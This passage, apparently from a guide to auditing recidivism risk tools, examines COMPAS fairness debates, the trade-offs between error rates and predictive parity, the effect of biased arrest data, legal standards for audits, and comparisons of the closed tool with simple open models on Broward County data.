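| Did not reoffend, scored 5–10 | 805 | 349 |
| Reoffended, scored 1–4 | 532 | 461 |
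| Reoffended, scored 5–10 | 1,369 | 505 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Share of those scored 5–10 who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

Among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a score of 5 or more. Among those who did reoffend, white defendants were 1.7 times as likely as black defendants to have a score of 4 or less.

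The story also described COMPAS as somewhat more accurate than a coin flip, because 61% of all the people it flagged went on to reoffend. A coin is the wrong comparison. Someone picked at random from the same file had a 45% chance of reoffending, so the flag added 16 points. (Both percentages are too high because of the data error that Barenstein found, but the gap between them is still 16 points in his corrected file.)

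### The replies

Northpointe answered in July 2016 with a paper by its researchers William Dieterich, Christina Mendoza and Tim Brennan, who objected that ProPublica had compared error rates without accounting for each group's reoffending rate. They tested instead for predictive parity, meaning that the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of people rated high-risk who reoffend, is the same in each group. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, agrees that COMPAS passes this test at the cut-offs of interest, and ProPublica's own PPVs, 63% and 59%, are close.

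A judge knows a defendant's score but not whether the defendant will reoffend, so the judge needs the PPV, which is how often a high-risk label is right. A defendant who will not reoffend has more reason to care about the false positive rate.

Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp wrote a second reply, *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*. They downloaded ProPublica's files, kept only the black and white defendants, and calculated how often people in each band were rearrested. (Anthony Flores, a criminologist, is not connected to the New York parole case.)

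| Band | Any arrest: white | Any arrest: black | Violent arrest: white | Violent arrest: black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 29% | 35% | 9% | 13% |
| Medium | 53% | 56% | 22% | 27% |
| High | 73% | 75% | 38% | 47% |
| AUC | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.70 |

Testing specialists generally call a test biased if the same score predicts different outcomes for different groups. Flores and colleagues checked this with a regression that predicted rearrest from age, sex, race and COMPAS score. Without the score, black defendants had 1.45 times the odds of rearrest. With the score included, the figure fell to 1.09, which was not statistically significant. They reported finding no evidence of racial bias.

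The conclusion is reasonable for general recidivism by their own definition. The remaining gaps are also the opposite of what the usual accusation implies, because black defendants were rearrested somewhat more often than white defendants in the same band. I would be more careful about the violence scale, where the gap in the high band is nine points. The violent recidivism rates are also probably too high for everyone, since the 17% base rate suggests they come from the file that leaves out people whose only new offenses were nonviolent.

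Calibration checks can also reveal a real fault. ProPublica reported that 61.2% of men rated high risk reoffended within two years, compared with 47.5% of women. Northpointe sold a separate scale for women, but Broward County did not use it.

We can also use the band rates to estimate how often pairs like the one in the opening story would occur. If we pick a black defendant from the high band and a white defendant from the low band at random, the chance that only the white defendant is rearrested is about 25% × 29%, or 7%. Roughly one such pair in 14 would look like Borden and Prater even if the tool worked exactly as these figures suggest.

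Flores and colleagues also objected, correctly, that ProPublica based its claim that the score performed differently by race on a result just short of the usual threshold for significance, in a sample of more than 10,000 people. Their objection that ProPublica reduced the tool's three risk bands to two categories is weaker, because when they counted only the high band as high risk, the false positive rate was still 14% for black defendants and 5% for white defendants.

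### Why both sides can be right

ProPublica and its critics were reading different ratios from nearly the same counts, and the ratios are tied together. Chouldechova set out the link in one equation, where p is the base rate, FPR the false positive rate and FNR the false negative rate:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The derivation takes three steps, starting with a group of N people:

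1. The number who reoffend is p × N. The tool catches a share (1 − FNR) of them, so the true positives number p × N × (1 − FNR).
2. The PPV is the share of flagged people who reoffend. For every true positive there are therefore (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives, and multiplying the two gives the total number of false positives.
3. The false positive rate divides that total by the people who did not reoffend, (1 − p) × N. The N cancels, and the equation is what remains.

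Suppose a tool has a PPV of 0.6 and a false negative rate of 0.35 in each of two groups of 600 people. In the group with a base rate of 0.5, 300 people reoffend and the tool flags 195 of them. Those 195 are 60% of everyone it flags, so it also flags 130 of the 300 people who do not reoffend, a false positive rate of 0.43. In the group with a base rate of 0.4, the tool flags 156 of the 240 people who reoffend and 104 of the 360 who do not, a false positive rate of 0.29. The false positive rates differ by 14 percentage points, even though a high-risk label is equally reliable in both groups and the tool misses the same share of reoffenders in each.

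In Broward the base rates were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. With PPVs so close, the false positive and false negative rates could not both have been equal across the two groups. If white defendants had kept their own PPV and false negative rate but had the black defendants' base rate, their false positive rate would have been 38% instead of 23%.

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proved a similar result for tools that give each person a probability. It considered three conditions: the scores are calibrated within each group, the average score of people who reoffend is the same in both groups, and the average score of people who don't reoffend is the same in both groups. All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the tool predicts perfectly.

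In a calibrated group, the scores add up to the number of people who reoffend, so the average score equals p, the share who reoffend. Let y be the average score of people who reoffend and x the average score of everyone else. Then p × y + (1 − p) × x = p, which rearranges to x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y). If two groups have different values of p but the same x and y, the equation holds for both only when y is 1 and x is 0, which means the tool never makes a mistake.

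COMPAS deciles are ranks, not probabilities, but the argument applies once an evaluator replaces each decile with the share of people in it who reoffended. It also applies to a judge working without a tool. A court that dropped COMPAS would still face this conflict, and the conflict would be harder to measure.

### How much of the gap is unavoidable

Under the equation, the size of ProPublica's gap depends on how accurate the tool is. If the PPV in the worked example were 0.8 instead of 0.6, the false positive rates would be 16% and 11%, and the gap would shrink from 14 points to 5. The gap is therefore inevitable only for a tool this inaccurate, used on groups with these recorded base rates.

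The gap has consequences even if it is inevitable. Chouldechova shows that if a high-risk label adds a fixed penalty, people who do not reoffend receive, on average, that penalty multiplied by the false positive rate. If a score of 5 or more meant an extra year in custody, Broward defendants who were not going to reoffend would serve an average of 5.4 extra months if they were black and 2.8 if they were white.

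She also notes that if the black false positive rate fell to the white level while the PPVs stayed equal, the tool would have to miss around 70% of the black defendants who reoffend, compared with 28% in ProPublica's counts. She thinks it may sometimes be better to let the PPVs differ a little, for example by using different cut-offs for the two groups, since even small differences in PPV allow much more similar error rates.

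Criminal records explain only part of the gap. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the odds of a score above 4 were 2.6 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants. After Chouldechova adjusted for age, sex, number of prior offenses and the seriousness of the charge, the odds were still 1.7 times as high. The Broward files lack most of the questionnaire answers, so nobody can tell from them whether the rest of the gap comes from questions on topics such as friends and schooling.

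These figures also don't show whether race, or a proxy for it, is an input. As far as is known, COMPAS does not use race, but a formula that used race and one that relied heavily on prior arrests could give the same people the same scores. Finding out requires a different kind of test, such as ProPublica's regression of the scores on race.

### When arrests are a biased record

Every figure so far uses arrests to measure reoffending. Chouldechova points out that American police cleared only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in the FBI's 2015 statistics, so some people counted as not reoffending probably did. If police catch offenders at different rates in different groups, a fairness test can give the wrong answer.

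Suppose 100 people in each of two groups score 7, and police later arrest 40 from each. The tool looks calibrated across the groups at that score. But if police catch 80% of the reoffenders in Group A, whose neighborhoods they patrol heavily, and 50% of those in Group B, then 50 people in Group A and 80 in Group B reoffended. Giving both groups a 7 therefore overstates Group A's risk relative to Group B's. The scores and outcomes would not reveal this, because they omit offenses that did not lead to arrest.

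Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, use this point against the base-rate defense of COMPAS. They write that they know of no evidence that black people commit crimes at a significantly higher rate, only evidence about who gets arrested. They argue that forcing a tool to treat groups more equally may only slightly reduce its accuracy at predicting crime, since some of the accuracy it loses was only in predicting arrests.

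This is a serious objection to treating 51% and 39% as true rates of offending. But it doesn't show that the true rates are equal, and an evaluator with only court records cannot settle the question. The article is less convincing when it argues that COMPAS makes the bias in its training data worse. It treats the Broward file as that training data, but the file contains scores that COMPAS produced in 2013 and 2014, years after Northpointe first built the tool, and the models that researchers fit to the file are not COMPAS.

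### Rare outcomes and other places

The equation also shows why a tool's record in one county is a poor guide to its performance in another. The likelihood ratio is the share of reoffenders the tool flags divided by the share of non-reoffenders it flags. For COMPAS in Broward, at a cut-off of 5, it is 63% divided by 32%, or 1.9. If both shares stayed the same in a county where only 20% of people reoffend, the PPV would fall from 61% to 33%. Two out of three flags would then be wrong, although the tool would be no worse at distinguishing reoffenders from non-reoffenders.

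The problem is most serious for violence. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026) puts the rate of violent rearrest before trial at 2% to 5% in most jurisdictions and the likelihood ratio of current tools at roughly 2 to 6. At a base rate of 3%, a tool would need a ratio of about 32 for even half its violence flags to be right. With a ratio of 2 to 6, 6% to 16% of the flags would be right, so a court would detain about 6 to 17 flagged people to prevent one violent arrest.

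The 50% mark is Pollanen's benchmark, borrowed from the "more likely than not" standard of proof, and bail law does not require it. But the calculation shows why a judge can learn so little from an AUC alone. If the outcome is rare enough, a tool with a respectable AUC can still be wrong about nearly everyone it flags. In ProPublica's violence counts, which used a two-year follow-up, the PPV was 20%. That was higher than the 11% base rate, but four out of five people flagged for violence were not rearrested for it.

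Pollanen also argues that heavy policing can lower a tool's highest achievable PPV. Many tools add up marks on a person's record, and people in heavily policed areas collect more marks even if they never commit a violent offense. More of them are therefore wrongly scored above the cut-off. The proof assumes that the marks are independent and equally common among future offenders in both groups, so it indicates the direction of the effect but not its size.

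In Broward, the likelihood ratio was 1.6 for black defendants and 2.2 for white defendants. These figures are consistent with Pollanen's argument but are not evidence for it, because a calibrated tool with a single cut-off will tend to have a lower ratio in the group with more high scores. The invented table at the start of this section has the same pattern, with ratios of 1.3 for Group B and 1.5 for Group A, and it involves no policing.

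### What the law asks of a fairness audit

Since the measures conflict, someone has to decide which of them matters, on grounds other than statistics. *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) looks for an answer in constitutional cases, statutes and regulations. It connects the choice of inputs to due process, and outcomes to equal protection, both between groups and between similar individuals.

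A gap like 45% to 23% would probably not be enough on its own to win a constitutional case. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), the US Supreme Court said that a disproportionate impact on one race is relevant but is not the only test of unconstitutional discrimination. Some state laws go further. California requires information on its pretrial tools' risk levels and predictive accuracy by race and gender, and on how each item is scored and weighted. Illinois prohibits its statewide tool from discriminating by race, gender, education, income or neighborhood.

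Nguyen and colleagues think outcome tests are the more practical audits for now because so many formulas are closed. They cite the conditions on Rudin's access in *Flores v. Stanford* as an example. They found no statute or regulation for these tools that clearly required similar individuals to get similar scores, though they think the Constitution supports the idea. Checking whether similar defendants get similar scores takes more than scores and outcomes, because the evaluator also has to know which defendants are alike.

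Their account also complicates Chouldechova's suggestion of different cut-offs. Courts apply strict scrutiny when a government treats people differently by race, which requires the policy to be the least restrictive way to serve a compelling interest. A county that set a cut-off of 5 for white defendants and 6 for black defendants would face that test. Separate cut-offs for men and women, which the federal prison tool PATTERN already has, would face a less demanding test.

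The statutes that Nguyen and colleagues quote don't specify how large a gap is too large. In *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026) describe a way to test whether the gap exceeds a tolerance the auditor sets in advance, say 5 points, using only predictions and outcomes. One version of the test is strict, for formal findings where a false accusation would be harmful. Others, for early warnings, are more sensitive but produce more false alarms.

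A rough calculation on ProPublica's counts, using a standard approximation instead of their method, shows why the tolerance matters. The gap in false positive rates is 21 points and, allowing for sampling error, almost certainly above 18, so it would exceed any plausible tolerance. The gap in PPV is about 4 points but could be anywhere from 0 to 8. An auditor with a 5-point tolerance could neither certify nor rule out a violation of predictive parity.

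### Cut-offs and versions

The choice of cut-off can change the story. The table shows what Flores and colleagues found at the two natural cut-offs for COMPAS.

| | Score 5 or more: white | Score 5 or more: black | Score 8 or more: white | Score 8 or more: black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 22% | 42% | 5% | 14% |
| False negative rate | 50% | 28% | 80% | 62% |
| PPV | 59% | 65% | 73% | 75% |

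At the higher cut-off, the difference in false positive rates falls from 20 points to 9, but the ratio rises from 1.9 to 2.9. A defender of COMPAS could therefore correctly report that the gap halved, and a critic that it grew. Readers need both rates as well as the comparison.

ProPublica chose a cut-off of 5 because Northpointe's guide says that medium and high scores draw more interest from supervision agencies. Critics preferred 8. Chouldechova notes that a cut-off that high misses most reoffenders, which is hard to reconcile with estimates that missing a reoffender is from 2.6 to more than 15 times as bad as a false alarm. The best cut-off for an evaluation is the score at which the agency acts differently, for example by recommending detention. If that score is unknown, the evaluator should publish the number of people and reoffenders in each group at every score from 1 to 10, so that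 readers can compute the rates at any cut-off.

The score bands may also have changed since the data were collected. A new norm group changes who scores "5 or more", so an earlier error rate for that cutoff may no longer apply. The AUC of the raw scores stays the same, because the norm group doesn't affect their order. Deciles can order people differently from raw scores if men and women have separate norm groups, since a man and a woman with equal raw scores can get different deciles. A revised formula, such as the one in COMPAS-R Core, can also change the order of the raw scores.

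The evaluator should therefore make a separate table for each period between such changes, because pooled error rates would not describe the tool as it was used in any period.

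## Comparing a closed tool with an open model on the same people

An accuracy figure for a closed tool is hard to judge on its own, because some outcomes are harder to predict than others. Testing an open model on the same people provides a baseline. If an open model using a few facts from court records predicts new offenses as well as the closed tool does, accuracy is not a reason for a county to accept a secret formula.

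### Setting up the comparison

The evaluator needs a test set with the closed tool's scores, the outcomes and some public inputs, such as age and prior arrests. The comparison then takes five steps:

1. Keep only people who have both a score from the closed tool and every input the open model needs.
2. Choose one definition of reoffending and one follow-up period, and use them for both.
3. Set part of the group aside and fit the open model to the rest.
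4. Score the people set aside with the open model, and put the closed tool's scores for the same people next to the results.
5. Calculate the same measure for both, and work out how much of the difference could be chance.

Setting people aside for testing guards against overfitting, which happens when a model learns chance patterns in its training data. Suppose that data includes three 34-year-olds with six prior arrests, none of whom reoffended. A flexible model may learn to predict that such people won't reoffend. It will look accurate on those three, but its prediction for the next 34-year-old with six arrests will be unreliable.

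Most researchers use cross-validation to avoid wasting data. They split the group into, say, five equal parts, fit the model to four and test it on the fifth, then repeat until they have tested on each part once. Every person then has a prediction from a model that wasn't fitted to their data.

AUC is a better measure than accuracy for comparing tools. Many early comparisons used accuracy, the share of people a tool classifies correctly at one cut-off. A rule that calls everyone low risk is right 55% of the time in ProPublica's original two-year file and 64% of the time in Barenstein's corrected file. In the corrected file, COMPAS with a cut-off of 5 is right 66% of the time, barely better than that rule. However, its AUC of about 0.70 in the original file shows that it ranks people much better than chance.

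### Volunteers and a two-input model

The best-known comparison is Dressel and Farid's *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (*Science Advances*, 2018), which put the number of COMPAS inputs at 137. Dressel and Farid drew 1,000 defendants at random from ProPublica's file and recruited participants through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each participant read 50 short descriptions giving a defendant's age, sex, current charge and criminal record, and predicted whether the person would reoffend within two years. After each answer, participants learned whether they were right.

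The participants were right 62% of the time on average, but individual results ranged from 38% to 80%. Twenty people judged each defendant, and their majority vote was right 67% of the time, compared with 65.2% for COMPAS on the same 1,000 defendants, according to *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018), an announcement from Dartmouth, where the two researchers worked. A second group who also saw each defendant's race did about as well.

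The vote and COMPAS agreed on 69.2% of the defendants and disagreed on the other 308. In each disagreement, exactly one of them was right. Since the vote was correct on 670 defendants overall and COMPAS on 652, the vote must have been right in about 163 of the disagreements and COMPAS in about 145. Two equally accurate methods would split 308 cases at least that unevenly about three times in ten, so these results don't show that either is more accurate.

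The article's other comparison, between COMPAS and simple models, matters more for evaluating COMPAS. Dressel and Farid fitted a linear model to the seven facts in the descriptions, and it was right 66.6% of the time, against 65.4% for COMPAS, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?* Route Fifty's *A Popular Algorithm Is No Better at Predicting Crimes Than Random People* (2018) reported that a model with only two inputs, age and total number of previous convictions, was right 67% of the time.

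### Replies about the volunteers

Most of the criticism was about the volunteers. *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid*, by Holsinger, Lowenkamp and six colleagues, mainly argued that the study gave laypeople an advantage. The descriptions contained almost nothing except facts that predict reoffending, whereas a judge has to pick those facts out of a thick file. The participants also got feedback after every answer, while judges rarely learn what happened to the people they released. Two of the eight researchers were among the three who had answered ProPublica in 2016, and all eight stated that they had no ties to COMPAS or Northpointe.

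They added that participants could earn a $5 bonus for exceeding 65% accuracy, on top of $1 for the task, and might have looked up the best predictors online. This is possible but hard to reconcile with the average participant falling short of the bonus. Their point about individuals is stronger, because COMPAS did significantly better than the average participant and only the pooled vote matched it. The individual comparison matters because a defendant normally faces one judge rather than a panel of 20.

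Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) tested these objections in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* by repeating the experiment with changes. They collected 32,250 predictions from 645 people, randomly chose who would get feedback, and added outcomes less common than rearrest for any crime. They also fitted their own logistic regression, a model that turns a weighted sum of inputs into a probability. The table shows the share of correct predictions for the Broward defendants.

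| Outcome | Share who had it | People without feedback | People with feedback | COMPAS | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any new arrest | 48% | 62% | 64% | 65% | 68% |
| New violent arrest | 11% | 60% | 83% | 89% | 89% |

The first row repeats Dressel and Farid's finding. In the second row, people did far worse because they kept predicting violence that didn't happen, even though the researchers had told them how rare such violence was. Feedback corrected much of this. COMPAS's 89% accuracy is no better than that of predicting that nobody will commit a violent offense.

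The same study also used two groups of people whom officials had scored with the LSI-R. Some participants saw only age, sex and number of past arrests, while others read a fuller description covering all ten areas that the LSI-R measures, such as drug use and friends. The extra information improved the regression's ranking but barely helped the participants. In a group of 1,954 probationers, 9% went back to prison or jail. The half that participants with fuller descriptions considered riskiest contained 58% of those who went back, compared with 50% for a random half, 74% for the LSI-R's riskiest half and 80% for the regression's.

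These results support Holsinger and colleagues on the value of statistical prediction, but they are not much of a defense for a closed formula. The regression did at least as well as the commercial tool in each of these comparisons. In the LSI-R data it used the tool's own ten sub-scores, so the researchers got a better ranking from the same answers just by choosing new weights for the local population. (In the smaller LSI-R group, of 311 people, the regression found 66% of reoffenders and the tool 62%, a difference of about four people.)

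Bansak (2018), in *Can nonexperts really emulate statistical learning methods?*, reanalyzed Dressel and Farid's data. He treated the share of the 20 participants who predicted a new offense as a probability and compared it with how often defendants actually reoffended. The crowd was overconfident, with shares too often close to 0 or 100%. A logistic regression and a more complex model gave probabilities much closer to the real rates.

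This comparison slightly disadvantages the crowd because the participants only answered yes or no. If all 20 think a defendant is 60% likely to reoffend, all 20 say yes, and the share of yes answers is 100%, not 60%. Bansak's probability tests also compared the crowd with models he fitted himself rather than with COMPAS, so they don't show that COMPAS outperforms the crowd. Sharad Goel, a co-author of the 2020 replication, had already cautioned in Route Fifty that a tie with COMPAS does not mean risk tools add no value.

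### Replies about the two-input model

In its reply to the article, equivant wrote that Dressel and Farid had probably developed their small model and tested it on the same data, which would make it look more accurate than it was. Overfitting is a reasonable concern, but it is unlikely to explain why the model was about as accurate as equivant's tool, because a formula with only two inputs can hardly overfit thousands of records. Lin and colleagues also fitted their regression to 6,214 Broward defendants and tested it on the other 1,000, and it was right 68% of the time.

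The company has a stronger case when it asks for external validation, meaning a test on people from somewhere else. Testing a model on held-out people from Broward can show only that it works in Broward.

Holsinger and colleagues dismissed differences of 0.02 in AUC as "minutiae" and said researchers should pay more attention to careful scoring and to how agencies use the results. By that reasoning, a difference that small does not matter when it favors the closed tool either. Their better argument is that risk tools do more than predict. An officer planning drug treatment or job training needs to know about a person's drug use and employment, which a formula based on age and convictions cannot supply. But an agency could get that information from a needs questionnaire and use an open formula for the risk score.

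### A rule list

Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, went further in simplifying the model. They wrote a program, CORELS, that searches for the best short list of if-then rules. One list it found for Broward reads:

- if the person is 18 to 20 and male, predict a new offense;
- otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three priors, predict a new offense;
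- otherwise, if the person has more than three priors, predict a new offense;
- otherwise, predict no new offense.

The program starts with about 120 possible conditions, such as "21 to 23 with two or three priors", and searches for the list of rules that minimizes the error rate plus a penalty of 0.005 per rule. An extra rule is therefore worth adding only if it corrects at least 0.5% of the training group, or about 31 of 6,217 people. The program discards whole families of lists once it can show that none could beat the best list found so far. When no families remain, it has proved that its list is the best. The proof covers only the training data and lists made from those conditions, so a different type of model could still do better.

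In ten-fold cross-validation on 6,907 defendants, the rule lists were right 66.5% of the time and COMPAS 66.0%, a difference of about 35 people. This counts medium and high COMPAS scores as predictions of reoffending. When the program was also allowed to use conditions based on race, none of the best lists included them.

A list like this is easy to check but crude. The 21-year-old from the PSA example has one prior conviction and a pending charge. If the pending charge counts as a prior, the person has two and the list predicts a new offense. If it doesn't count, the list predicts none. A user therefore needs the exact definition of "prior" as well as the rules. The list also gives only yes or no, so a judge cannot use it to see that one person is a little riskier than another.

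The studies by Dressel and Farid and by Angelino and colleagues both used ProPublica's original two-year file, which included 998 extra reoffenders. This may have helped the open models slightly, because they were trained and tested on the faulty file, while COMPAS was not trained on it. An evaluator repeating either study should refit the models to the corrected file.

### Six models on 1,954 people

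Wang and colleagues compared COMPAS and the PSA with several open models on their 1,954 Broward defendants, using AUC, which does not require a cut-off. They used nested cross-validation, choosing each open model's settings by a further round of cross-validation within each training group, so that the test people played no part in that choice either.

| Model | AUC, new charge within two years | AUC, new charge within six months |
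|---|---|---|
| Explainable boosting machine | 0.664 | 0.622 |
| Additive stumps | 0.651 | 0.620 |
| COMPAS general score | 0.631 | 0.609 |
| RiskSLIM (a short points score) | 0.624 | 0.585 |
| Decision tree | 0.613 | 0.549 |
| PSA new-arrest score | 0.605 | 0.577 |

The explainable boosting machine adds up a separate curve for each input, plus a few for pairs of inputs, so a reader can see on a chart how much each input contributes. The best model that the researchers considered too complicated to interpret reached 0.670 over two years, and the explainable boosting machine did about as well.

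The two-year points score gives a person one point for being 31 or younger, one for having at least four prior misdemeanor charges, and one for having had a charge in the last three years. The formula 1 / (1 + exp(2 − points)) converts the total to a probability: 12% for no points, 27% for one, 50% for two and 73% for three. The 21-year-old in the PSA example would probably get two points, one for age and one for the recent pending charge. The score has only four groups, yet it ranked people almost as well as COMPAS did with ten.

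All the AUCs in the table are low. Flores and colleagues, using ProPublica's filtered file, found about 0.70 for COMPAS. The tool was the same, so the difference probably comes from the people studied and how the researchers counted new offenses. If the filters used for the table mostly kept people with longer records, the remaining people would be more alike and harder to rank by any method. AUCs are comparable only when they cover the same people and the same outcome, so an open model's 0.664 in one study can't be compared with 0.70 for COMPAS in another.

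Arnold Ventures, which created the PSA, paid for part of the study, and two of its staff commented on the article. There is no sign that this helped the PSA, which came last over two years in Broward. The researchers' own interests matter as much. Rudin, who had publicly criticized closed tools, helped develop both RiskSLIM and CORELS and co-wrote the rule-list article. The two studies therefore aren't independent, although anyone can check the published code.

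### How much of the gap is chance

If the researchers had happened to draw 1,954 different people, every AUC in the table would have been a little different. The standard error measures how much. A common formula for it, known as Hanley–McNeil, needs only the AUC, written A, the number of people who reoffended, m, and the number who did not, n:

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (m − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (m × n)

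Q₁ is the chance that two randomly chosen reoffenders both outscore the same non-reoffender, and the formula approximates it as A / (2 − A). Q₂ is the chance that one reoffender outscores two non-reoffenders, approximated as 2A² / (1 + A). With a base rate of 45.5%, there are 889 reoffenders (m) and 1,065 non-reoffenders (n). For COMPAS, A is 0.631, so Q₁ is 0.461, Q₂ is 0.488, and the standard error is about 0.013. The 95% range, roughly two standard errors either way, is 0.606 to 0.656.

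The three-point score, at 0.624, is well inside that range. The best open model, at 0.664, is just outside it, but checking whether one figure falls inside another's range is the wrong test, because both models scored the same people. If the sample happens to include many people who are hard to predict, both AUCs fall together and the gap between them hardly changes. The standard error of the gap therefore depends on r, the correlation between the two AUCs from one sample to the next:

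SE(gap)² = SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r × SE₁ × SE₂

The published averages don't include r, so the table shows each gap for two possible values. A gap usually has to be about two standard errors wide to count as statistically significant.

| Comparison over two years | Gap in AUC | Standard errors if r = 0 | Standard errors if r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best open model and COMPAS | 0.033 | 1.9 | 2.6 |
| COMPAS and PSA | 0.026 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
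| COMPAS and three-point score | 0.007 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The best open model probably beat COMPAS in this sample. Its lead is statistically significant if r is above about 0.1, and two tools that rely on criminal history are very likely to be more closely related than that. The difference between the three-point score and COMPAS is not statistically significant. If r is 0.5, an evaluator would need roughly 25,000 people to detect a gap of 0.007, more than the 18,610 whose scores the Broward sheriff released.

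An evaluator with the individual records can run a paired test, such as a simple bootstrap, instead of guessing r. The evaluator draws 1,954 people at random from the test set, allowing repeats, calculates both AUCs for that draw and records the gap between them. After a thousand draws, the spread of the gaps shows how far chance could have moved the result. Wang and colleagues offer the Broward data on request, so another researcher could do this.

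The published figures can mislead in two ways. First, the standard deviation reported beside each average, such as 0.027 for the explainable boosting machine, is the spread across five test groups of about 390 people each. The uncertainty of the average is less than half as large. Second, the "best open model" was chosen after the results came in. When several models are compared on the same test data, the top score is usually partly due to luck, so the gap of 0.033 is probably a little too big. An evaluator can avoid this by naming the open model before looking at the test results.

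### The advantage of local training

The open models had a large advantage over COMPAS because they were trained on Broward defendants and tested on other Broward defendants. Northpointe had fixed its formula earlier, and nothing public suggests that it used Broward's cases. To measure how much local training matters, Wang and colleagues trained models on about 250,000 people in Kentucky and tested them in Broward, using only inputs that both places record.

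| Model | AUC in Broward, trained in Broward | AUC in Broward, trained in Kentucky |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.669 | 0.615 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 0.663 | 0.612 |
| Random forest | 0.657 | 0.619 |
| RiskSLIM | 0.622 | 0.568 |

All nine models trained in Kentucky scored between 0.568 and 0.619 in Broward, below COMPAS at 0.631. The gap between the best of them and COMPAS is too small to show which is better, but the short points score is clearly worse. The lead that open models had in Broward therefore seems to come at least as much from training on local data as from better methods.

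A formula developed in one place may not work well in another, as the results for age show. In Broward, reoffending was most common from about 18 to 29 and then declined. In Kentucky, it peaked in the early to mid 30s. Kentucky's version of the three-point score leaves out age and gives one point for having at least two prior arrests, another for at least three and a third for at least five. In Broward, that formula would give the same score to a 19-year-old and a 60-year-old with the same number of prior arrests.

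The Kentucky data differed in ways that handicapped the exported models, so this comparison is not enough to conclude that COMPAS transfers better than open models. The researchers applied the conviction rule, which they used only in Kentucky, to the inputs as well as the outcomes. A model that learned to add a point for two prior arrests ending in conviction would give that point to many more people in Broward, where any arrest counts. The exported models had also learned to predict convictions but were tested on charges. COMPAS had no such mismatch in its inputs because local officials filled in its own questionnaire.

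Missing inputs are a less likely explanation. The Kentucky records lack age at first offense and juvenile charges, and COMPAS uses both kinds of information. But models trained on Broward data without those inputs did about as well as models that had them.

In the reverse test, models trained in Broward reached AUCs of 0.626 to 0.704 in Kentucky, compared with 0.711 for the PSA and about 0.75 for the best models trained in Kentucky. The PSA, which was developed on much broader data, did slightly better than the best model trained on Broward County alone, though its Kentucky scores also drew on out-of-state records.

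Wang and colleagues' results suggest that if a county has enough data to train its own model, a simple one could match or beat a commercial tool. A county with a few hundred past cases would have to borrow a formula from elsewhere, and these results give it no reason to expect a borrowed open model to be more accurate than COMPAS.

### Other handicaps for the closed tool

COMPAS also had a disadvantage unrelated to training, because Broward applied a scale apparently built for parolees to people awaiting trial. The two groups may differ in ways that change how much each input matters. Wang and colleagues defend testing the score on the decisions officials used it for, which is reasonable for judging Broward's choice of tool. A company could fairly reply that the result doesn't show how well the scale works for parole.

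Judges in Broward could also act on the COMPAS scores but never saw the open models' scores. Detaining high scorers, or supervising them closely enough to prevent some offenses, makes COMPAS look worse than it would if nobody had acted on its scores. The open models are affected less because they disagree with COMPAS about many of those people. The size of this effect in Broward is unknown.

Scoring mistakes also affect the comparison. Officials typed in the answers behind each COMPAS score, while the researchers computed the open models' scores from court files. Wang and colleagues note that data entry errors appear to be common in COMPAS scores. A court that adopted an open model would make errors too, so the model would probably do a little worse in daily use than in a study.

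Using reported deciles also lowers COMPAS's AUC slightly, because two people with different raw scores can share a decile and the AUC then counts them as tied. An evaluator who has the raw scores should use them.

COMPAS had one clear advantage over the open models in that its general score draws on questionnaire answers about drug use and criminal associates. The extra information produced no visible gain in Broward, perhaps because the answers were unreliable or because criminal history already captured most of what they could add. That result may not hold everywhere, since fuller information did help Lin and colleagues' regression rank people in the LSI-R data.

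The evaluator could make the comparison fairer by training the open model on one county's data and testing both tools in another county that uses the same definitions, or at least by training on earlier cases and testing on later ones. If only one county's data is available, it helps to report the results of an open model developed elsewhere, such as the PSA, next to those of a locally trained one.

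### What a tie means

The three studies agree that, on the Broward data, the secret formula gave no visible gain in accuracy over two or three facts from a court file. This is enough to reject the claim that a court must accept secrecy to get accurate predictions, at least for general recidivism in that county. The evidence for violence is more limited, because Wang and colleagues' results table has no AUC for the COMPAS violence score.

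In its reply to Dressel and Farid, equivant said the tie confirmed that COMPAS is a valid tool. That is partly right. If volunteers, regressions and a commercial tool are all right about two times in three, the limit probably lies in how predictable people are from this kind of information, and COMPAS may be close to it. But the two-input model may be just as close, and it is free and any defendant can check it.

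Two tools can be equally accurate but make mistakes about different people. In Dressel and Farid's study, COMPAS and the majority vote had nearly equal accuracy but disagreed about 308 of the 1,000 defendants. A model that matches the accuracy of COMPAS may therefore be a poor guide to why COMPAS gave a particular defendant a score of 8. This hardly matters to a county deciding which tool to buy, but the choice between two equally accurate tools could determine whether that defendant is rated high or low risk.

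## Inferring the hidden formula and checking individual scores

To explain why COMPAS gave a defendant an 8, an evaluator has to predict the tool's scores instead of later arrests. Evaluators usually do this with a surrogate model, a simple model fitted to a closed tool's scores to guess how the tool works.

### Fitting a model to the scores

Using the same test set as before, the evaluator fits a model that predicts the tool's score instead of the outcome. The inputs are whatever the public data contains, such as age, sex and prior arrests. The fitted weights show which of these go with higher scores and by how much.

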